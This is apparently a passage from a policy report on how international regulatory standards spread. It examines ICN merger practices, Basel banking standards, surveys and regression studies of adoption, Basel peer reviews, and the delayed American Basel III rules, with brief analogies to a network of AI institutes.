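In 2016, agencies' total conformity across all the practices surveyed ranged from 34% to 95%. Even the agencies that had written the practices did not report complete conformity. These totals combine major and minor matters. The International Competition Network's *Draft Self Assessment Tool* (2018), a draft of the form behind the survey, includes questions on whether a merger must have a local nexus and whether the agency has a website.

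The 2011 review found that 22 of the 87 members with merger rules met all four practices that Coppola and Lagdameo checked. Nine of the 22 had met them from the start, twelve had reformed their rules, and one had set up its system after the ICN adopted the practices. Most of the 22 were European, partly because 45% of all members with merger rules were. Many had large economies and long experience of reviewing mergers. Coppola also says that the practices fit every aspect of the American and EU systems, and concedes "a grain of truth" in the charge that they help large agencies export their rules.

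However, the EU did change its own rules to fit. In 2004 it stopped requiring a signed agreement and dropped its seven-day filing deadline, citing the ICN's practice on timing as an inspiration. This supports Slaughter's account, and theories based only on market size do not predict it. The evidence would be stronger if the EU had followed the example of a small agency rather than a text it had helped to write.

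### Reasons and obstacles

In the 2016 survey, 65% of respondents had used the practices when reviewing their merger rules. Some used them to find faults in the rules, others to draft new provisions or to persuade colleagues and politicians. In a 2010 ICN survey, more than 75% of 54 agencies reported that they were using the practices or had used them, and about 60% that the practices had contributed to a change. The 2016 figure for use is lower, perhaps because the larger group of respondents included less enthusiastic members.

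An agency's use of a document is weak evidence that the document caused a reform. For its 2005 report, the ICN interviewed officials and private lawyers in 27 jurisdictions that had changed their merger rules or proposed to. Nearly two-thirds of those that had made changes mentioned the ICN's recommended practices as an influence. But Latvia wanted to match EU rules and did not consult the practices, while Norway copied the EU and assumed that EU rules conformed to them. A survey would record both countries as moving towards the ICN's standard, although they were drawn by a large neighbouring market.

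Reputation mattered in other cases. A South Korean delegate told an ICN conference that Korea had raised its thresholds in direct response to the recommendations. Coppola recounts that in 2011 the head of a prominent European agency responded to an external review of who conformed by declaring in a conference hallway that reforms in line with the practices were coming. Publishing outsiders' findings may therefore put more pressure on agencies than asking them to grade themselves.

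The most common obstacles in 2016 were the cost and difficulty of changing legislation and of winning agreement outside the agency. In 2011 members also put legislation first, followed by resources, and mentioned the complexity of some practices and the language they were written in. Agencies found it easier to make changes that they could make by themselves. Brazil introduced an informal fast track for simple cases, and one of its three competition agencies cut its average time on them from about 40 days to 24. Few AI institutes would need a new law to change how they test a model, so legislation should hinder them less than it hindered competition authorities, though a shortage of resources could well hinder them more.

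Some agencies also had a considered reason to refuse. Israel's authority kept its market-share threshold after studying several years of its own cases and concluding that, without it, too many harmful mergers would have escaped notification. Slaughter would call this informed divergence, but it counts the same as neglect in a conformity score.

### Since 2016

Up to 2011, no member with conforming thresholds had replaced them with non-conforming ones. Since the 2016 survey, Germany and Austria have added thresholds based on the price paid for a company, to catch purchases of young digital firms with few sales but a high value. Anderson and Culliford regard this as a step backwards, because companies must now judge what the full price is and whether the firm they are buying is active in the country "to a significant extent". The two authorities' joint guidance on these questions is more than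 30 pages long.

Germany had helped to draft the original practices, and its officials had cited them to legislators as a reason for reform. It left the shared standard when it saw a problem that the standard did not address, and the ICN could not stop it. Anderson and Culliford have a stake in the matter because they write from the side of advisers to merging companies, who want fewer and simpler filings. They also doubt that there was a problem to fix. But Germany's move shows that a conformity score can fall because a well-equipped agency is trying something new.

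No later survey shows how many others have followed, even though this is the best measured of the International Competition Network's (ICN) practices. The most recent implementation survey on the ICN's *Merger* page is from 2016, and a 2021 survey covers only joint ventures. Anderson and Culliford wanted the ICN to repeat the exercise every three to five years, and found that the self-assessment tool on its website was not working. In 2024–25 the merger group was rewriting its separate practices on how to analyse a merger, according to the ICN's *Merger Working Group (MWG) Short Form Work Plan* (2024).

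### Adoption of the Basel standards

In the comparable 2015 figures for banking, mentioned earlier, 19 of 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries used none of the 22 newer Basel components, 21 used one to nine, and five used ten to thirteen. The Global Economic Governance Programme took these figures from a survey by the Financial Stability Institute, a body at the Bank for International Settlements that supports bank supervisors worldwide. The programme chose these countries because it thought them the least likely to adopt the newest and most complex standards, so the results do not show average adoption worldwide.

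As with local nexus, the adoption rate depends on how adoption is defined. Of the 45 countries, 26 (58%) had at least one of the 22 components of the newer standards in effect, five had at least ten, and none had all 22. Based on the bands, the 45 countries together had between 71 and 254 components in effect out of a possible 990, so the average country was using between 7% and 26% of the package. The 19 countries with none were staying with the simpler rules of Basel I.

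These countries had good reason to be selective. The local nexus practice reduces the number of cases a small agency must handle, while many of the newer Basel components add to a supervisor's work. Basel II, for example, lets banks calculate their own capital needs with internal risk models, which the central bank must then be able to check. A shortage of skilled supervisors is often the biggest constraint in poorer countries, according to the Oxford researchers, and missing credit ratings and credit information add to the difficulty.

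Adoption spread after 2015. Of the eleven countries and regions that the Oxford researchers studied in depth, three had at least one of the newer components in 2015, and all but Ethiopia did by January 2019. That is a much faster rise than any in the merger surveys, but a country needed only one of 22 components to be counted, and its regulator could choose the easiest.

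## What predicts adoption: statistical studies

Surveys show how many agencies report following a shared standard, but not why some follow it and others do not. Some researchers have looked for an explanation by comparing adopters with the rest. They collect data on each country, such as the size of its agency, the wealth of its economy and the networks it belongs to, and estimate how strongly each factor is associated with adoption when the others are held constant. These comparisons rarely prove cause, because countries that differ in one way usually differ in others that nobody measured. They can still count against a theory if the countries that should be likely adopters under it adopt no more than the rest.

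### Who fills in the form

In *Conformity with International Recommendations on Merger Reviews* (2006), the economists Evenett and Hijzen studied four of the ICN's merger practices: how long a review may take, what companies must file at the start, how openly an agency publishes its rules and decisions, and whether a country regularly re-examines its merger system. None of the four concerns local nexus. The data came from a 2004 survey commissioned by the business group that had paid for the 2003 survey. Competition lawyers sent the same form to the heads of 74 agencies and to one local lawyer or academic in each jurisdiction. The 1,279 usable answers came from 56 jurisdictions, and Evenett and Hijzen counted an answer as conformity only if it reported full conformity.

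The lawyers received forms from 33 agencies and 43 outsiders in 60 jurisdictions, so only 16 jurisdictions had both. Among countries with similar economies, an answer was about 33 percentage points more likely to report full conformity where only the agency had replied than where only an outsider had. That is a very large gap for questions the lawyers had tried to make objective.

Generous self-scoring by agencies may not explain the whole gap. In jurisdictions where both an agency and a local lawyer filled in the form, the lawyers generally sided with the agency when the two disagreed, yet reported conformity was no higher than where an outsider had answered alone. If agencies everywhere scored themselves generously, it should have been higher. Agencies that replied alone may have come from countries that differed in other ways, or an agency may be more careful when a local lawyer is likely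 to fill in the same form.

A jurisdiction's rank can depend heavily on who scores it. Neither US antitrust agency replied, but a private law firm did, and the United States ranked 26th. Evenett and Hijzen estimate that it would have ranked 8th if one of the agencies had replied instead. When they treated every jurisdiction as if only its agency had answered, Spain rose from 35th to 12th, Germany fell from 2nd to 13th, and 30 of the 56 jurisdictions moved ten or more places.

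The exact ranks are less reliable than the general warning. The calculation behind them gave each jurisdiction its own baseline and also adjusted for the type of respondent. But each jurisdiction has only one type of respondent in the data, so the calculation cannot distinguish a generous scorer from a country that really conforms, and the split between the two depends on an arbitrary choice in the method. The 33-point estimate avoids this problem because it comes from a regression that describes countries by their economies instead of giving each its own baseline. The warning still applies to the ICN's own counts of 2007 and 2016, which relied entirely on answers from agencies, the respondents who reported the most conformity.

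### Founders and later joiners

Evenett and Hijzen tested twelve hypotheses. They looked at the identity of the respondent and at whether the agency had helped draft the practices, had founded the ICN, was independent of its government or had a new merger law. They also looked at ties to the EU or the United States, legal traditions, the size of the economy, the agency's resources, foreign takeovers, political pressure and openness to imports. They used probit regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here full conformity on one question.

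Separate regressions for the ICN's founders and for the agencies that joined later gave different results. The table shows the main estimates from the regressions that include all the factors, converted to percentage points.

| Change in the chance of reporting full conformity | Founders | Later joiners |
|---|---|---|
| Agency alone answered, not an outsider alone | +41 | +27 |
| Twice the professional staff | no clear effect | +4 |
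| Twice the value of foreign takeovers of local firms | +11 | +1 |
| Foreigners buy far more firms than locals buy abroad | +36 | −11 |
| Member of the EU, candidate or associate | no clear effect | +13 |

The row on foreigners buying more firms than locals buy abroad compares a hypothetical country where foreigners spent $3 billion on local firms and local firms spent $1 billion on firms abroad with one where the two sums were equal. Several estimates, including the one for staff, are significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten.

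Staff numbers therefore matter only a little for the later joiners, many of which are developing countries. On these figures, filling in the form itself goes with as much extra reported conformity as doubling an agency's staff seven or eight times. Measuring resources by budget gives a similar result. Some staff numbers were missing, and Evenett and Hijzen predicted them from the other factors.

The link also weakens under other tests. When partial conformity counts as full and all the factors stay in, the staff effect among later joiners falls to about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The effect holds up under this change only if the legal and institutional factors are left out. A short-staffed agency may be able to adopt part of a practice but not all of it. The economic factors also did not predict conformity among later joiners once Evenett and Hijzen removed the questions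 on transparency. So the link between staff and conformity is largely a link between staff and publishing. This makes sense, because agency staff have to write the guidelines and the reasons for decisions, while a legislature can put a review deadline in a statute.

Among founders, resources made no clear difference, perhaps because most already had enough people. But Zambia, a founder with a small agency, ranked fifth on these four practices before any adjustment. In 2011 it still required companies to notify mergers of any size, so a small agency can report high conformity on some practices while its country's law departs from another.

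Foreign takeovers are associated with higher conformity in both groups. An agency that reviews many of them deals with foreign lawyers and regulators who know the international practice and will notice if the agency departs from it. The effect is small for later joiners, though, and it disappears when Evenett and Hijzen measure resources by budget instead of staff.

The most surprising result is that political pressure was associated with less conformity among later joiners but more among founders. Evenett and Hijzen assumed that politicians press an agency to block foreign takeovers when foreigners buy more in the country than local firms buy abroad. The later joiners' lower conformity suggests that they kept their rules loose enough to do what politicians wanted. Evenett and Hijzen suggest that a founder's agency may use international practice as a defence, since any discrimination against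 foreign buyers would then be easy to see.

The result for ICN founders, however, rests on only fourteen countries, which supplied 261 of the answers. Mexico ranked first before adjustment and Zambia fifth, and in both countries foreigners probably bought far more than locals bought abroad, so these two may account for much of the effect. This problem would be worse in a similar study of the AI institute network, which has ten members.

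Later joiners that were closer to the EU tended to conform more, which fits what Latvia and Norway told the ICN about copying EU merger rules. Cooperation agreements with the United States had no clear effect. Most other legal and institutional factors also predicted little, including agency independence, which Evenett and Hijzen could measure only by whether the agency's office was inside a government ministry.

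Founders as a group were about 19 percentage points more likely to report full conformity than other members with similar economies and institutions. They may have believed more strongly in the practices, or they may have written the practices to match what they already did. If the second explanation were right, the agencies that drafted these four practices should also score higher, but after controlling for the other factors, they did not.

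The study cannot test whether the ICN itself made a difference, because every country it covers was a member. It also uses data from a single moment. A government that cares about competition policy may both hire more staff and pass better rules, in which case paying for more staff elsewhere would not bring the same rules. As Evenett and Hijzen point out, another survey of the same practices would show whether agencies that grew also conformed more afterwards.

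### Countries that received help

The same paper compares later joiners that received technical assistance on mergers between 2000 and 2003 with those that did not. Recipients were about 13 percentage points less likely to report full conformity. This does not show that the assistance made agencies worse, because donors tend to help agencies that are already behind.

To correct for this, Evenett and Hijzen tried to isolate the part of the assistance that did not depend on how well an agency was doing. They predicted which countries would receive help based on whether the country had been communist, its income per head, and whether it had colonial links with Britain, France, Spain or the United States. When they used the predicted assistance in place of the real assistance, a method called instrumental variables, the 13-point gap shrank to about 4 points.

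The shrinkage supports the idea that help went to weak performers, but it does not show that the help had no effect. The margin of error around the new estimate runs from about 28 points lower to 20 points higher. The paper's table marks the estimate as statistically significant, even though this range includes zero. The method also assumes that a communist past, for example, affects merger rules only through the assistance it attracts. That is hard to believe, since formerly communist countries had to write their competition laws almost from nothing. Finding out whether training works requires evaluations of the training itself.

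### Which countries take up Basel II and III

Bank regulation offers a better test of why outsiders adopt a standard, because researchers can study the many countries outside the Basel Committee. According to VoxEU's *Basel standards and developing countries* (2018), 90 of 100 non-member jurisdictions had at least partly implemented Basel II or were doing so. Using the same survey, Jones and Zeitz's *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (2017) divides Basel II into ten components and finds that 71 jurisdictions had adopted at least one by 2015, but that the average was only three and a half. For the newer Basel III, which it divides into eight components, the average was 1.3.

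Jones and Zeitz then asked which countries adopted more, using 2008 data on 115 countries outside the Committee for Basel II and 2015 data on 100 for Basel III. The best predictor was the size of the financial sector, measured by credit to private firms and households as a share of GDP. A country one standard deviation above another on this measure (a typical gap between countries, here 39% of GDP) had adopted about two more components of Basel II, but only 0.3 more of Basel III.

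Having at least one domestic bank operating abroad was associated with a country adopting 1.15 more components of Basel II and 0.76 more of Basel III. These banks want to reassure regulators in the countries they enter. Countries with large stock markets and good credit information also adopted more of Basel II. This is what one would expect if regulators chose rules that suited their banks.

The evidence on capacity is mixed. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on a World Bank index of regulatory quality adopted one more component of Basel II on average. The number of supervisors per bank did not predict adoption, even when China was left out. Jones and Zeitz suspect that the data on supervisors are poor, since China reported 16,546 and New Zealand reported seven. The regulatory quality index may not be a much better measure of capacity, because it combines the opinions of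 firms and other outsiders about a country's regulation in general.

Countries with well-capitalised banks did not adopt more of the rules either, which suggests that regulators were not holding back because their banks would have to raise more capital. The likelier obstacle is the work the rules create, though Jones and Zeitz infer this from the complexity of the components that countries avoid and from what supervisors told the Financial Stability Board, not from the staffing numbers.

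These estimates overlap, so they can't be added together. Jones and Zeitz tested one factor at a time, alongside the size of the financial sector, because many poor countries lacked data and would have dropped out of the study if every factor had been included at once. A country with banks abroad probably also has better regulators and more credit information, so the estimate for each factor includes some of the effect of the others. The survey was also voluntary, and regulators who had adopted something were probably more willing to reply.

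### Adopting what connected countries adopt

In a second paper, *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery*, Jones and Zeitz (2019) tested whether countries follow the countries they are connected to. In 2008 Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign-owned banks. Colombia's came from rich countries that had adopted much of Basel II, and Colombia had adopted six of the ten components. Some of Madagascar's came from Mauritius and Mali, which had adopted much less, and Madagascar had adopted one.

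For each country, Jones and Zeitz calculated the average number of components in the countries it was connected to, which statisticians call a spatial lag:

S = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here y is the number of components a foreign country has adopted, and w is its weight. Unconnected countries have a weight of zero, and connected countries have equal weights that add up to one. A country connected to five others with two components each therefore scores 2, while a country connected only to one with ten components scores 10. The study then estimated how many more components a country had adopted when its score the year before was one point higher, holding constant the size of its financial sector, its region, its recent dealings with the IMF and several other factors.

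They did this for five kinds of connection, including trade as a check. If trading partners mattered as much as banks and supervisors, the results would reflect general contact with the world economy rather than anything specific to banking.

| Connection between countries | 2008 (96 countries) | 2013 (65 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Own banks operate there | +0.57 components | no clear effect |
| Shared network of bank supervisors | +1.09 | no clear effect |
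| Same credit rating, so rivals for investment | no clear effect | +0.28 |
| Foreign banks from there operate at home | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Trade | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The 2008 result for networks is the strongest statistical evidence in banking that meeting other regulators changes what a regulator adopts. Jones and Zeitz studied twelve networks, most of them regional, such as the Caribbean Group of Banking Supervisors. Countries adopted more when their network colleagues had adopted more. A typical difference between countries in their colleagues' adoption was associated with a difference of nearly one component in their own, about the same as the effect of a typical difference in the domestic factors.

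But the estimate is probably too high. If every member of a network adopted more than one component for each additional one its colleagues adopted, adoption would accelerate and all members would soon have every component. The estimate probably also reflects something other than influence between colleagues.

EU law may explain part of the network effect. It obliged member states to apply Basel II, including those with no seat of their own on the Committee, and supervisors from central and eastern Europe had a network. These countries would have adopted together even if their supervisors had never met. Controls for region would remove the difference between Europe and other continents, but not the difference between EU members and their neighbours. The network effect is no longer clear in the 2013 figures, which leave out EU members. Jones and Zeitz offer another explanation, that large economies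 such as Brazil and China had joined the Committee by then and the smaller ones still outside it were more concerned with attracting investment.

The apparent network effect held up in both years under a method that deals better with countries influencing each other at the same time, which is evidence that the effect is real. That method required either adding the Committee's own members, which had promised to adopt Basel II, or ignoring every connection to them. When they were added, trade partners also appeared to matter, so that version may have picked up more than contact between supervisors.

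### Insider trading and the problem of who joins

Securities regulation has the longest run of data. Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, studied insider-trading rules, which stop people from trading shares on secret company information, in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006. They found that cooperation among regulators was related to convergence in national policy. A network effect should be easiest to find in this field, because the SEC trained so many foreign securities regulators.

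With thirty years of data, researchers can examine whether cooperation or the rule came first, which they cannot do with a single survey. But a country that has already decided to modernise its markets may join a network and pass a law soon afterwards without the first causing the second. Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, note that researchers knew very little about why particular jurisdictions join networks. Without knowing that, it is hard to say how much of the convergence would have happened without the networks.

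*The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* (2010) explains the adoption of the same kind of law without relying on networks. Governments were more likely to adopt and enforce insider-trading laws when they were competing for investment and when they faced re-election under electoral rules that let voters punish them for a poor economy. The more governments competed for investment, the less electoral rules mattered, and vice versa. The network explanation could also be right, since a regulator may learn how to write such a law from colleagues abroad while ministers agree to pass it to attract investors.

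### How the rival theories fare

The findings fit Simmons's account of market pressure fairly well. Countries whose banks operated abroad had the most to lose if foreign regulators distrusted them, and they adopted more of Basel. Trade made no clear difference in the main results, which also supports the account, because Simmons predicts pressure from the particular markets that firms want to enter and not from the world economy in general. Investors seem to have put similar pressure on the smaller countries in 2013, though a regulator that copies a country it competes with for investment may be protecting its reputation as much as its banks' funding.

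There is little statistical evidence of coercion by the IMF, but the test is weak because an average across countries could hide real pressure in both directions. The IMF advised Belize against adopting Basel II and strongly encouraged francophone West Africa to adopt it.

Data on supervisor networks in 2008 and on insider trading give some support to Slaughter's account, but they can't separate learning from copying. The pattern of Basel II adoption looks more like judgement than imitation, because regulators outside the Basel Committee mostly chose the simpler components and went further where their financial sectors were more developed.

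Verdier's emphasis on domestic politics fits the ICN's later members, which conformed less when foreigners were buying local firms. It does not fit the founders, unless international practice gave their agencies some protection from politicians. Drezner's theory is almost untested here, because the United States and the EU had agreed to the ICN's practices and to Basel II before the surveys began.

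All the results on mergers and Basel concern conformity as reported by agencies or local lawyers. Jones and Zeitz cite spot checks of national laws that found the Basel answers generally accurate, but they draw no conclusions about implementation.

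## What outside reviewers find: assessments of banking rules

Most of the evidence on adoption so far comes from people describing their own country's rules. Since 2012 the Basel Committee has also run the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in which supervisors from other members compare a member's banking rules with the Basel text, grade them and publish the result.

### How a review works

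The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the current review procedure. A review takes about a year. The country first assesses itself, and a review team then checks that assessment. The Committee's Secretary General chooses the team leader, usually a Committee member or an official of similar rank, and the secretariat chooses four to six experts who are independent of the country under review.

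Two experts cover each part of the rules. One flags everything in the national text that does not clearly match the Basel standard. The other removes from that list any differences in wording that would have no practical effect. The country's authorities then explain the remaining deviations or supply data on them, and the team may meet local banks without the authorities present.

Next the team judges how much each deviation matters. Where it can, it calculates the effect on a sample of banks that together normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets. Suppose a bank has capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets (its assets, each scaled by how risky it is) of 100, which gives a capital ratio of 12%. If national law exempts assets that would add 10 to the risk-weighted total under Basel, the Basel ratio is 12 ÷ 110, or 10.9%. The team uses its own judgement for deviations it can't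 measure this way, such as a missing rule on how banks oversee their risk models. It also counts a deviation that is harmless today if there is a reasonable chance that it will matter within three years.

| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations on financial stability or on fair competition between international banks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
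| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

The team grades each component of a standard and then the whole. The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest component grade. A rule stricter than Basel does not make up for a lax one elsewhere. The team's report includes a country's reasons for deviating, but they do not improve its grade.

A country can improve its grade during the review by changing its rules. Its authorities see the findings in draft, and the review team takes account of any amendment they finalise before a cut-off date, usually two and a half to three months before publication. Banks may get up to six more months to apply the amendment. If a worthwhile amendment needs more time, the Committee can postpone the cut-off, ordinarily by no more than three months.

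Three or four other officials check whether the grades fit the findings, and the Committee approves the report by consensus. The country under review may comment at the Committee's meeting but takes no part in the decision. The only sanction is publication of the report, which lists the deviations, the corrections the country made during the review, the reviewers' names and the country's reply.

### What members corrected

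The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025) lists 81 reviews up to December 2025, excluding follow-ups. It includes 19 each on capital, liquid assets for a 30-day crisis, stable funding and large exposures to single borrowers, and five on the extra rules for the world's most important banks. In October 2026, the Committee added the first reviews of the leverage ratio, a simpler capital measure that does not adjust for risk.

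Reviewers found more than 1,200 deviations in the capital reviews, according to the Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020), and members corrected most of them before the reviews ended. Reviewers found more than 200 in the first set of liquidity reviews, and members corrected the vast majority. The capital reviews averaged more than 60 deviations each, although all the countries had committed to applying the standards.

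The assessments show more directly than any of the surveys or statistical studies that a network without legal force can change its members' written rules. A reform in those studies might have had many causes, but here a country changed a particular clause within months of foreign reviewers objecting to it. Still, some of these countries were writing new rules anyway and would have found some of the faults themselves. The body that runs the programme also produced the count, which treats a loose definition and a large exemption alike.

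The grades describe the rules after correction, so they overstate how well members write rules when nobody checks. On capital, 15 of the 19 jurisdictions were graded compliant, three largely compliant, and one, the European Union, materially non-compliant.

### The European and American grades of 2014

The Basel Committee published its reports on the EU and the United States on 5 December 2014. It rated the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, and the United States "largely compliant". Every other member reviewed by then had received the top grade, according to *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

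A Canadian supervisor led the team that reviewed the EU, with experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. A Swiss supervisor led the American review, and five of the other seven members came from the European Commission or from authorities in EU countries. Reviewers who expect their own country to be reviewed have a reason to be lenient, so it counts in the programme's favour that these teams marked down the two most powerful members. But the teams depended on those members for numbers. The European Banking Authority, an EU body, calculated how much the EU's deviations mattered.

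According to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), eight of the 14 components of the EU's rules were compliant and four were largely compliant. The main problems were in the other two, one of which covered banks that estimate risks with their own models. EU law let these banks permanently use standard risk weights for some loans, including loans to governments, whose weight can be zero. It also lowered the weights for loans to small and medium-sized firms.

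The worse fault concerned derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A derivative loses value if the other party's finances weaken, even if that party never defaults. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this loss, called credit valuation adjustment (CVA). The EU exempted contracts with public bodies and non-financial companies, and the reviewers graded the whole component non-compliant.

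The American faults came from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which bars banking regulations from referring to the ratings of credit rating agencies. Basel's rules on securitisation (turning bundles of loans into securities) and on trading risk relied on such ratings. Of the 13 components, these two were materially non-compliant, four were largely compliant and seven were compliant, according to Mondaq's *The Basel Committee issues report assessing the US implementation*. Under the one-step guidance in today's handbook, each overall grade is the highest that the worst component's grade would have allowed.

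In its reply, printed in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), the EU praised the reviewers' rigour but disputed some of their conclusions. The Committee had decided that September to rework the CVA standard, and the EU saw little sense in changing its law before it knew the result. On insurance subsidiaries, the EU objected that the reviewers had relied partly on an answer to a "frequently asked question" that the Committee had issued after members agreed the standard. Under the current handbook, such an answer cannot be the only basis for a finding.

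Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament called the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy". In October 2012, the EU commissioner in charge had reacted furiously to an earlier, preliminary review, which had marked the EU's draft definition of capital as materially non-compliant. By 2014 the grade on that component had risen to largely compliant, and Bruegel's analysis suggests that EU negotiators had convinced the review team that the deviation's effect was smaller than it first thought. Under the handbook, reports must not be negotiated, but reviewers can still be persuaded about how much a deviation matters.

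Neither 2014 grade led to a quick correction. In the Basel Committee's *RCAP jurisdictional assessments* (2017), the form on which members report later changes, the American agencies reported nothing new on capital for 2016. The 2018 form repeats this. In November 2020 the Committee's table still showed both grades. By then the Committee had finished rewriting the CVA standard, the EU's worst component, so the standard changed before the grade did.

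### Large members and small ones

These cases suggest that small members correct their rules while large ones keep theirs, but the full list of grades only partly supports this. China and Japan were compliant on capital, while South Korea and Indonesia got the same grade as the United States. The EU and the United States also did well where the rules suited them or were easy for them to adopt. Both were compliant on the extra requirements for globally important banks in 2016, and the United States was compliant on liquid assets, where the EU, India and Saudi Arabia were only largely compliant.

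Some of the difference comes from who has the power to change a rule. In its reply, the EU noted that the reviewers thought two of its faults needed new legislation, and the American faults came from an act of Congress. A bank supervisor can rewrite its own regulation before the cut-off date but cannot get a legislature to change a statute in that time. Merger authorities also named legislation as their most common obstacle. The EU's exemptions also made it cheaper for banks to do business with governments and companies at home, and Verdier expects domestic interests of this kind to defeat a network's standards.

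A large market helps a member tolerate a bad grade. Bruegel's analysis quotes a senior policymaker's maxim that "compliance is influence", meaning that members who apply a standard faithfully have more say in the next one. It warns that the EU was losing this influence and giving others a precedent for their own exceptions. The EU evidently accepted these consequences. But only four jurisdictions fell short of the top grade on capital, too few to separate the effect of market size from that of legislation.

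The Basel Committee has reviewed the United Kingdom separately since it left the EU. In December 2025 the Committee rated the UK's rules on both stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). All ten jurisdictions that the Committee had reviewed on both standards by late 2020, including Argentina and Indonesia, had received the top grade.

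### Supervision and safety

An RCAP team assesses banking rules but does not check whether supervisors enforce them or banks follow them. It reviews only the Committee's members, so it will not grade Kenya's central bank.

The IMF and World Bank assessments against the Core Principles fill part of this gap, since they also cover countries with no seat on the Committee. They are part of the Financial Sector Assessment Program, a wider study of a country's financial risks. The assessors examine the full range of supervisory practice and the conditions it depends on, and use a similar four-step scale. They come closer to assessing implementation than an RCAP team does, but they must rely more on judgement, because how well an agency supervises is harder to check than whether a clause exists.

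The Oxford researchers found little evidence that countries with good marks on the Core Principles have safer banks as a result, but such evidence would be hard to get in any case. Banking crises are rare, and a country with a competent government is likely to have both better supervision and fewer crises, whether or not the Core Principles help.

The RCAP grades are also a poor guide to how much capital banks hold. When the EU received the lowest grade on capital, the reviewers noted that most major EU banks held far more capital than Basel required. All 20 banks in the sample exceeded the minimum, according to Mondaq's *The Basel Committee assesses the EU implementation of the Basel capital framework* (2014). In 2025, EU banks had an aggregate ratio of 15.73% for the highest-quality capital, while large American banks averaged about 13%, according to Tran's *Basel III endgame* (2025), an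 analysis for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

These ratios need to be read with care, though, because a lax counting rule raises the reported figure, as in the example, where the ratio rose from 10.9% to 12%. According to Bruegel's analysis, investors could not tell how much lower European ratios would be under the full standard.

The Committee reports that large international banks almost doubled their highest-quality capital after 2011, and it gives Basel III much of the credit for their strength when Covid-19 arrived. This is the Committee's assessment of its own standards as a whole, and it does not show that countries with better grades had safer banks. The Committee has also published five studies of whether banks in different countries calculate risk in the same way, but it cannot do the same for the newest rules until members have fully implemented them.

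### The American delay

The Committee completed Basel III in December 2017. Members were to apply the final changes from January 2022, but the Committee later moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. One of the main changes limits how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own risk models. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 60, the bank must use 72.5. With a capital requirement of 10%, it would then need 7.25 in capital instead of 6. Another change tightened the rules for the trading book, the securities and derivatives that a bank holds to trade.

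In July 2023 American regulators proposed a version of the Basel rules that was stricter than the original in places and would have required large banks to hold 16% more of the highest-quality capital. The banks fought it, and the Trump administration later replaced Michael Barr, the proposal's main sponsor, with Michelle Bowman as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision.

On 19 March 2026 the regulators withdrew the proposal and issued a new one, which the law firm Freshfields summarises in *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026). Only nine banks would have to apply the new Basel rules. Those rules alone would raise the largest banks' capital requirements by 1.4%, but combined with changes to stress tests and the surcharge on the biggest banks, they would lower requirements by 4.8%. The comment period ended in June. On 1 December 2026, nearly four years after the agreed date, the Federal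 Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

By then several other members had adjusted their own timetables. The table draws on Tran, EconoTimes and Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), which summarizes a March 2026 discussion among regulators, bankers and politicians.

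| Jurisdiction | Latest reported position on the final Basel III rules |
|---|---|
| Japan | Large banks have applied them in full since March 2024 |
| Switzerland | In force, including the trading-book rules, since 2025 |
| European Union | In force since January 2025, except the trading-book rules, which it has delayed twice, to 2027 |
| Canada | Mostly in force, but in 2025 it suspended increases in the floor on model results |
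| United Kingdom | Final rules issued in January 2026 for January 2027, two years late; banks may use existing market-risk models until 2028 |
| United States | Second proposal issued in March 2026; not final on 1 December |

The delay spread because banks from these countries compete for the same business. If the EU tightens its trading rules before the United States does, a bank in Paris has to hold more capital for a trade than its rival in New York. The Paris bank complains to its regulator, which can avoid the problem by waiting. Each postponement gives banks elsewhere another example to cite. According to Tran, European banks pointed to the delays in the United States and Britain, and Canada cited slow progress elsewhere and uncertainty over tariffs. The British regulators extended the use of old market-risk models to leave room to align with the future American rules. The European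 Commission is studying the American proposal and is ready to offset differences that hurt EU banks.

The pattern of delays also fits this explanation. According to the Basel Committee, the credit-risk rules, the operational-risk rules and the floor were in effect in about 85% of member jurisdictions in September 2026, but the market-risk rules were in effect in only a little over 40%. The market-risk rules apply to trading, where large banks compete most directly across borders. But they are also complicated, and some members might have been late with them anyway.

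Other governments could have gone ahead without the United States, as Japan and Switzerland, both home to globally important banks, did. The American delay made waiting easier to defend, and governments probably used that defence more when their own banks pressed harder. One regulator at the Eurofi discussion blamed the differences between countries largely on lobbying by major international banks. This case differs from the one Simmons described, in which the dominant centre has already made a rule and other states decide whether to copy it. Here, the governments that waited postponed a rule they had already agreed to because the dominant centre had not yet decided what to do.

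### Tailoring or dilution

Many of the officials responsible would deny that they are breaking an agreement. Basel sets minimum standards for internationally active banks, and RCAP teams do not grade the choices it leaves to national authorities. A country may therefore reasonably apply simpler rules to its small banks, as Britain plans to do from 2027. Bowman described the American departures as "modest deviations" that deal with problems specific to the United States.

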